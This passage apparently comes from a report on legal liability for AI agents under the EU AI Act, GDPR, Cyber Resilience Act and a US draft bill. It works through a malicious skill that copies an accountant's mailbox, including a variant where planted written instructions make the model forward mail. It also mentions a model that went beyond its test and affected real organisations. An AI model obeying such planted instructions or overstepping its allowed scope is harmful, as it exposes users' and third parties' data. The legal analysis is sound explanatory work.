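The EU AI Act separates the provider of a general-purpose model, here the lab, from the provider of a system that uses it. The lab must document the model and give companies that build on it the information they need to understand its capabilities and limits. For the most powerful models, the lab must also test for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model itself against attack.

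The company that sells the email assistant is the system provider, and the accountant, who uses it for work, is a "deployer". The system provider's duties depend on how the system is used. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must meet cybersecurity requirements and agree in writing with their suppliers on what the suppliers will provide. The written agreement isn't required of suppliers of free and open-source tools, who would include many skill authors.

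An assistant that answers email and books meetings is unlikely to be high-risk under the AI Act, so the company mainly has to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The Act therefore adds little protection against a malicious skill, even though it regulates both the lab and the company.

### The SAFE AI Act draft in the United States

As of early December 2026, no US federal law regulates frontier AI in this way. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on liability, as it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

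Such a law would reverse part of what the labs' contracts now do, because a contract between a lab and its customer cannot take away an outsider's right to sue. It would matter most when an agent causes harm without an attacker being involved, as when Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its test and affected real organisations. Its effect on attacks is less certain, since the attacker may have intended the agent's action even if the lab did not.

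### If the follow-up skill steals the accountant's mail

Suppose the accountant and the company are both in the EU, the assistant includes an installed app, and a script in the skill she downloaded has copied her mailbox to a stranger's server.

The company can best fix the problem because it hosts the skill and can disable it for every customer. It can also change the harness so that a skill's script cannot read a whole mailbox. The Cyber Resilience Act will require it to repair such weaknesses from December 2027. Until then, its duty to act comes mainly from its contract with the accountant and from data protection law. The marketplace can remove the skill but may have no legal duty to look for it. The lab has nothing to repair if the script ran without involving the model.

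The duties to notify are clearer, and most of them come from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because the mail contains clients' personal details:

| Who has to notify | Whom | Under what conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The company | The accountant, without undue delay | The stolen mail contains personal data (GDPR) |
| The accountant | The data protection authority, within 72 hours where feasible | The theft is likely to put people at some risk (GDPR) |
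| The accountant | Her clients | The risk to them is high (GDPR) |
| The company | The national cybersecurity team and ENISA, within 24 hours | The theft is a severe incident, or exploited a flaw in the assistant (Cyber Resilience Act) |
| The company | The lab | It believes someone has compromised its account with the lab (contract) |

No rule in the table guarantees that other people who installed the skill will hear about it. The company must tell its own affected customers, but people who use the same skill with another company's agent depend on the marketplace to warn them.

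The thief ought to pay, but the accountant will probably never find him. Her most realistic claim is against the company, and it depends on their contract and whether the company's security was adequate. Her clients could seek compensation under the GDPR from her or the company if either failed in its duties. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software sold from 9 December 2026, would not help her much. They compensate individuals for destroyed or corrupted data, but the thief only copied hers, and the rules exclude data used professionally.

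The company could recover little from the lab and might have to pay it instead. If a client sued OpenAI over the theft, the company would probably have to cover OpenAI's costs, because the claim relates to the company's application. Anthropic's terms require the company to defend Anthropic against claims related to the company's "Inputs", meaning anything that it or its users submit to the model. If the skill had used written instructions instead of a script to make the model forward the mail, those instructions would arguably be an input, even though a stranger wrote them and the company's customer installed them. The company would then have to pay for Anthropic's defense.
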